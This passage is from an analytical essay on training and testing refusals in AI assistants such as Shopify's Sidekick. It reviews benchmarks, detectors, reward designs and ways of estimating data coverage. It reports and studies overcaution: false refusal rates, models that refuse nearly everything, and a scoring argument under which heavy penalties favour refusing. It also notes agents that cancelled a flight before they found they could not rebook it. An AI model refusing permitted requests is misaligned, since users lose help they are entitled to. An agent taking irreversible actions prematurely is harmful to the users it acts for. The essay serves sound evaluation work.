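That score leaves out what a developer most needs to know. On TriageSQL, the detector had a precision of 77.2%, a recall of 99.8% and an accuracy of 85.0%, which together imply that about half the test questions were in the positive class. Ren and colleagues describe the task as detecting unanswerable questions, but they give answerable ones the label 1, so either could be that class. For 1,000 requests of which 2% are unanswerable, the difference is enormous:

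| Positive class | Correct refusals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | 20 | About 295 |
| Answerable questions | 14 | 2 |

The detector is also less reliable when the database has a column close to the one the question needs, such as revenue instead of gross profit. It has to be retrained for each new kind of database, and it needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. It also treats ambiguous questions as unanswerable, so Sidekick would need another way to decide when to ask the merchant for clarification.

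### Changing the response

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, suspected that the wording of refusals was part of the problem. A typical training refusal opens with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gives a reason. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only how the responses to the harmful requests were written. The table shows false refusals on XSTest:

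| Response to harmful requests in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 61% | 51% |
| Reason, then stock phrase | 40% | 40% |
| Reason only | 29% | 25% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 20% | 17% |

Kim and Kim conclude that the stock phrase encourages a model to rely on superficial cues. This makes sense, because the same opening fits every harmful request and a model can often predict it from an alarming word, whereas a specific reason has to fit the request. The models in the last two rows were slightly less safe. On two sets of harmful requests, they complied between 2% and 8% of the time, compared with at most 2% for the models with the stock phrase first.

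The idea should carry over to capability refusals, though Kim and Kim didn't test any. A merchant can learn what she needs to know from "Shopify doesn't store customers' occupations" without an apology. That refusal is also harder to misapply to a request for customers in Iceland.

OpenAI went further and dropped the choice between refusing and complying. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe how the older model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks remotely, then refused a version that asked for the same information in more suspicious words. Their replacement allows three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general enough to be harmless, and a refusal that suggests an alternative. During reinforcement learning, each response earns

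r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s is its safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose detailed instructions score h = 1 and s = 0.1, a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are then 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the general explanation. (The scores are invented.)

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's traffic. The new method produced safer responses to ambiguous requests than refusal training did, and was about as safe on the other prompts. Among safe responses, helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. That scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score, so some of the gain was guaranteed. OpenAI also ran the comparison itself. The safety improvement on ambiguous requests is a better argument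 for the method because it doesn't depend on the helpfulness scale.

Safe completions suit policy refusals because a partial answer can be both useful and harmless. But a partial answer to the doctors request could be a tag search that returns an empty list, which is the original failure. The assistant could offer the search as an alternative if it explained that Shopify doesn't record occupations.

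### When refusing is worth more than answering

How readily a system should refuse depends on how bad its mistakes are. Lee and colleagues built this into TrustSQL's score. A correct query or a correct refusal scores 1, a false refusal scores 0, and a wrong query scores −c, whether or not the question was answerable. They suggest leniency for experiments and a heavy penalty for places such as hospitals.

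Let f be the chance that a request is feasible and a the chance that the model's query is correct if it is. The expected scores are

answer: fa − c(1 − fa)
refuse: 1 − f

If f and a are both 95%, the query has a 90.25% chance of being correct. At c = 1, answering is worth 0.9025 − 0.0975 = 0.805, more than the 0.05 for refusing. At c = 10, answering is worth 0.9025 − 0.975 = −0.0725, so the system should refuse. Refusing becomes the better choice when c exceeds about 8.7.

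Setting the two scores equal gives the lowest f at which answering is worthwhile:

f = (1 + c) / (1 + a(1 + c))

With a = 95% as before, the system should answer if the chance that the request is feasible is above 51% at c = 0, 69% at c = 1 and 96% at c = 10. Once c exceeds 19, it should refuse even requests that are certainly feasible, because the penalty for one wrong query in 20 is larger than the reward for the 19 correct ones. At that point, improving the queries would reduce false refusals more than adding any amount of refusal data.

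The score also depends on the share of infeasible questions in the test. Half of TrustSQL's test questions are infeasible, so a system that refuses everything scores 50% whatever the penalty. On traffic with 2% unanswerable requests, it would score only 2%. At c = 10, only 2 of the 56 results that Lee and colleagues report across systems and databases beat 50% on TrustSQL, with 51.4% and 50.1%. The system that scored 50.1% got the same score at every penalty, so it must have refused nearly everything. These were 2024 systems, and newer ones would probably do better.

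A penalty of 10 may be reasonable for a hospital, but it is probably too high for most customer segments. It makes refusal the better choice whenever a request has more than about a 4% chance of being unanswerable, and at that threshold, 24 out of 25 refusals would be false.

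## Whether the examples represent real requests

A model can do well on constructed test requests and still fail with real users. Coverage is how much of the real variety of refusal-worthy requests a dataset contains. A constructed dataset can differ from real traffic in four ways:

- **Missing reasons.** Nobody listed a reason for refusing, so no example has it. Von Recum and colleagues' categories, for instance, had no good place for a missing database field.
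- **Missing phrasings.** The dataset includes the reason but not the way users express it. It might contain "Find customers who are doctors" but nothing like "Who should I invite to a talk on medical billing?"
- **Wrong frequencies.** Some kinds of request are much more common in the dataset than in traffic, or much rarer.
- **Expired labels.** The label was right when someone wrote it, but the product or the policy has changed since.

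Generating more examples from the same categories may add phrasings, but it won't add reasons for refusal that the categories omit. It can also make the frequencies less like those of real requests.

### Shopify Flow

The best measurement of such a gap comes from another part of Sidekick, and it concerns synthetic training data in general, not just refusals. Shopify Flow lets merchants automate their shops with workflows made of triggers, conditions and actions. Shopify wanted Sidekick to build these workflows from plain-English requests, but it hadn't launched the feature, so it had no requests to train on. Shopify describes how its engineers worked backwards from workflows that merchants had already built by hand:

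1. They sampled workflows that had run in the past week, from merchants with at least two such workflows, and kept one of each type.
2. A language model wrote a request that could plausibly have led to each workflow.
3. They constructed the series of tool calls that an ideal assistant would make to build it.

They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on this data and tested it on 300 hand-made examples meant to cover the expected uses of Flow. After they improved the format of the data, the model matched the existing assistant, which ran on another company's model. But when they gave it 1% of real traffic, merchants activated its workflows 35% less often than the existing assistant's.

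Shopify lists four kinds of request that the 300 examples didn't cover: changes to existing workflows, email settings, integrations with other companies' software, and questions from merchants who didn't want a workflow at all. The method explains the first and last omissions. If every example starts from a finished workflow, every request will ask for a new one, never for an edit or an explanation. For the same reason, the method can't produce a refusal. Merchants' existing workflows presumably did include some emails and integrations, so the training data may have had too few of them, or too little variety.

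To close the gap, the engineers built a judge that scored several things separately, including whether the assistant had understood the request and whether it had proposed a workflow only when one was appropriate. They also tagged workflows by trigger, condition, action and integration to find where the model did badly. Email workflows accounted for 25% of failures and varied condition patterns for another 16%. The engineers added examples of both, and of editing, and retrained the model weekly. The gap closed in two weeks, and the model now serves most of Flow's Sidekick traffic.

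The 35% figure is less reliable than the list of missing requests. Shopify doesn't give the number of conversations or the activation rates, and its engineers came to regard activation as a noisy measure that reflects merchants' behaviour rather than the model's quality. It would be especially poor for measuring refusals, since a merchant can't activate a workflow that Sidekick correctly declined to build. Yet the weekly training examples come from conversations in which the merchant activated a workflow, so the same success filter excludes refusals unless they reach the training set by another route.

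### Harmful requests in real conversations

An older comparison, *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), covers requests that might call for a policy refusal. The researchers randomly sampled requests made to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks and labelled 7.1% of them as toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool at the time caught only 11.7% of the toxic requests, and Perspective API, another widely used tool, caught 2.7%.

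They then trained the same small model on different datasets and tested each version on the real requests. The table shows some of the results:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (machine-written statements) | 20% | 61% | 31% |
| RealToxicPrompts (text from the web) | 37% | 68% | 48% |
| ConvAbuse (conversations with older chatbots) | 60% | 47% | 52% |
| Six older datasets combined | 50% | 37% | 43% |
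| ToxicChat's own training half | 76% | 69% | 72% |

The older dataset that most resembled the test was the most useful, and combining all six did worse than using it alone. However, most of these datasets contain human-written text, so the comparison is mainly between different kinds of real text. The model trained on ToxicChat also had an advantage because its training data came from the same website, fortnight and annotators as the test. There seems to be no similar comparison for capability refusals, and the moderation tools have changed since 2023.

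The share of harmful requests also varies from one real log to another. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in its collection of chatbot conversations, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat. A developer who copied the share from a public log could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, even before considering the harmful requests the tool missed.

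### Prompts that never get a refusal

A dataset can also lose coverage after someone has written the requests. *Safety for Whom?* generated 40,293 harmful political prompts and instructed Qwen3-8B, the model to be trained, to refuse them. A second model checked whether it had. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.9%) had no acceptable refusal.

The obvious step is to discard these prompts, but they are the ones that the model answered even when told not to, so they may be the ones it most needs to learn from. (Requiring judges to be unanimous loses hard cases in a similar way.) The researchers tried two repairs, separately and together:

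- **Escalate** retries the prompt up to four times in all, with stronger instructions to refuse in the later attempts. This left only 79 prompts (0.2%) without a refusal.
- **Graft** attaches a general refusal that the model had written for another prompt. This is cheap and works for any harmful prompt, but the refusal can't say anything about the request.

Grafting would be a bad way to make capability refusals, because a refusal borrowed from another example would be false if it named a different missing field. Retrying is safer, as long as the check confirms both that the response is a refusal and that its stated reason is correct.

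Neither repair makes the prompts more realistic. The generator wrote them in the voices of 38 invented personas, 28 of them radical in some way. Because it tended to write short prompts, the researchers also drew a target length for each one from a fixed list. The personas and target lengths add variety, but *Safety for Whom?* includes no requests from real users, so nobody can tell whether the mix is realistic.

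### Labels that expire

If Shopify added an occupation field, refusing the doctors request or any paraphrase of it would become a false refusal. A developer can record what each refusal depends on, such as "no occupation field" or a particular rule in the policy, so that a program can find the affected examples when the schema or the policy changes. The developer also needs to record what successful queries depend on, because removing a feature turns some of them into requests to refuse.

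Smaller changes matter too. The Flow product team often revised the descriptions of Sidekick's tools, and Shopify found that the model's behaviour drifted unless engineers made the same revisions in the training data. Accuracy improved when they changed a tool's name in the training data from `flow_app_agent_task_search` to `task_search`, the name the live system used. Refusals are probably at least as sensitive to such changes, since a model can learn from a tool's description what the tool can't do.

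### Estimating coverage

The simplest check is to count the examples in each category and compare the counts with those from a labelled sample of real requests. This shows which categories are too common or too rare in the dataset. It can reveal a reason for refusal that the categories omit only if the people labelling the sample have an "other" option and someone reads what they put there.

Clustering doesn't need a list of categories. The developer converts the constructed requests and a sample of logged ones into embeddings, groups similar requests, and reads the groups with many logged requests but few constructed ones. But similarity between embeddings mostly reflects general meaning, and the right response can depend on a detail. "Find customers who are doctors" and "Find customers tagged 'doctor'" would probably end up in the same group. A group can therefore look well covered even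 if all its constructed examples are answerable.

Neither method estimates how much is still missing. For this there is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. In a random sample of n requests, let N₁ be the number whose reason for refusal appears only once. The chance that the next such request will have a reason not yet seen is approximately

N₁ / n

Suppose a random sample of traffic contains 602 requests that deserve a refusal, and 60 of them have a reason that appears only once. (The 602 matches Shopify's set of refusal annotations, but the 60 is invented.) The estimated chance that the next such request has a reason not seen in the sample is 60/602, or about 10%. If you remove each of the 602 requests in turn, 60 of them have a reason that doesn't appear among the other 601. The next request should have a new reason about as often.

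A reason behind 1% of refusal-worthy requests would have a 99.8% chance of appearing in a sample this large, so the unseen 10% must be spread across many reasons, most of them much rarer than that. Adding two or three categories would therefore barely help. Teaching the model to check the schema might help more, because nobody would have to predict which field a merchant will ask about.

The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides the reasons. If each missing field counts as a separate reason, instead of all of them counting as "missing field", many reasons will appear only once and the estimate will be much higher.

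The formula works only for a random sample of real requests, and a constructed set isn't one. Von Recum and colleagues' dataset has 8,000 examples per category, so no category appears only once and the estimate would be 0%, even though their list has a gap. If a developer asked writers for 602 requests, each with a different reason, the estimate would be 100%. Both results would come from the instructions for building the set rather than from real traffic. The formula might be just as meaningless for Shopify's annotated requests, whose origin is unknown.

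With a random sample, though, the developer can measure the coverage of a constructed set. If the reason for refusing also appears in the constructed set for 480 of the 602 real requests, the set covers the reasons behind about 80% of refusal-worthy traffic.

Labelling is the obstacle, because if 2% of requests deserve a refusal, finding 602 such requests means labelling about 30,000. Lin and colleagues avoided about 60% of their labelling by using a moderation tool to set aside requests that were almost certainly harmless. In a trial, this missed only 1 of 48 toxic requests. A judge could similarly set aside requests that a database can obviously answer. But silent failures often look answerable, so people should still label some of the requests it sets aside.

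### Why a held-out test isn't enough

Suppose a developer splits one constructed dataset into a training set and a test set. The dataset covers the reasons for refusing 90% of the real requests that should be refused. The trained model correctly refuses 90% of those requests but only 20% of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%, but it will score 90% on the test. A larger test set of the same kind would make the 90% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 83%.

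*Safety for Whom?* reports different results from two tests of false refusals. The researchers added about 5,000 harmless political prompts to a training set, each generated as the counterpart of a harmful one. On held-out pairs from an earlier version of the same generator, false refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 53% to 5%. On XSTest, which other researchers wrote, the rate stayed at 13%. XSTest covers many subjects besides politics, so the new data had less chance to help. But a developer who tested only on the held-out pairs might have concluded that false refusals were almost solved.

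Having someone else write the test doesn't guarantee that it represents real requests, either. People made Flow's 300 test examples by hand and a model wrote the training requests, but both reflected the same expectations about what merchants would ask.

The main alternatives differ in what they can reveal:

| Test | Missing reasons | Missing phrasings | Wrong frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out constructed requests | No | No | No |
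| Random sample of logged traffic | Yes, if users asked | Yes | Yes |
| Small deployment | Yes, if users ask | Yes | Yes |
| Broad public benchmark | Some | Some | No |

All of them can also have expired labels unless someone checks the labels against the current product.

### Testing on real traffic

Shopify points out that hand-picked "golden sets" test only the cases a developer already knows about. Its labelling procedure starts with two product experts, who independently label 25 random conversations. If their agreement is very low, around 0.2 on Cohen's kappa, they rewrite the criteria. The agreement they eventually reach is the upper limit of what to expect from a judge.

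This is a sensible way to start, but 25 conversations are too few to test how people label refusals. If 2% of requests are unanswerable, there is a 60% chance the sample won't include any. The developer should add a batch that a judge has flagged as possibly unanswerable, and keep it separate from the random sample so it doesn't distort the frequencies.

A small deployment also shows what users do after a refusal. A merchant who learns that Shopify doesn't store occupations may ask for something else, and the old assistant's logs don't contain that conversation. The developer can start with 1% of traffic and increase the share if the results stay good.

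How much a developer can learn from this depends on the amount of traffic. Shopify says Sidekick's data-query agent serves up to 2,000 requests a minute. At that peak rate, 1% of traffic would be nearly 29,000 requests a day, and if 2% of those were unanswerable, there would be about 580. For a product with 500 requests a day, 1% of traffic would include only one unanswerable request every ten days, so the developer would need a much larger share or a longer trial.

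People still need to label some of the new conversations to find failures, because an empty list of doctors wouldn't necessarily lower any activation rate. Shopify also suggests checking a judge against past experiments that compared two versions of a product, to see if it picks the version that did better with users. A live test also exposes real users to the model's mistakes, which may be acceptable for customer segments but not for requests where a missed refusal could be dangerous. In those cases, the developer can first run the new model on logged requests without showing anyone its responses.

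### Tests across many kinds of unanswerable question

Public benchmarks can show whether a model has learned to refuse for reasons that its developer didn't list. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 datasets and chose 20, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sorted these into six scenarios, which they say can overlap and don't cover every case. None is specifically about a missing tool or database field.

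Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, report scores for newer models than the original study tested, on one dataset per scenario. The table shows how often each model abstained when it should have:

| Scenario | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Unclear what the user means | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Depends on personal opinion | 86% | 93% | 100% |
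| Missing details | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Answer has changed recently | 73% | 36% | 20% |

The samples were probably small. For example, all three percentages for questions of opinion would fit a test with only 14 such questions. The bottom row may also contain outdated labels. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the latest date covered by any model's training data, but a newer model may know the new answer. If Pan and colleagues kept the original labels, Gemini 3's 20% could partly reflect better knowledge. Gemini 3 did have the highest accuracy on that dataset.

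We would learn little from an average over such different scenarios, and the same is true of other benchmarks. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on instructions for robots. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction wasn't there, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

The benchmark closest to Sidekick's situation is *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that use tools. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and the two versions in each pair differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the data. The agent should carry out one version and either decline the other or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always refuses scores zero. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7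 with 59.4%. Missing tools were the easiest problem, with an average score of 67%, and conflicting evidence was the hardest, with 28%. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that they couldn't make the new booking the user wanted.

Missing tools were the easiest case, which is mildly encouraging for capability refusals. But language models generated these tasks, so they may not be typical of what users ask, even though human reviewers judged 94–98% of a sample to be well designed.

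*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is one of two benchmarks that include the newest models. It tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one made abstaining the only correct choice, but this raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. GPT-6 Astra abstained on 63% of the questions when the correct answer was present, while GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did. Abstaining is reasonable in either version if a model can't identify the correct answer, though, so some of Astra's abstentions on the original questions may have been justified.

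*EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, helps distinguish abstaining out of caution from abstaining for lack of knowledge. On 12 questions with too little evidence to answer, each asked three times, Astra abstained all 36 times and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained 35 times. On answerable questions that asked the models to recognize something in the images, Astra abstained 38.8% of the time and Opus 5.5 only 4.2%. Astra declined 25 of these questions on every attempt, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of them correctly every time.
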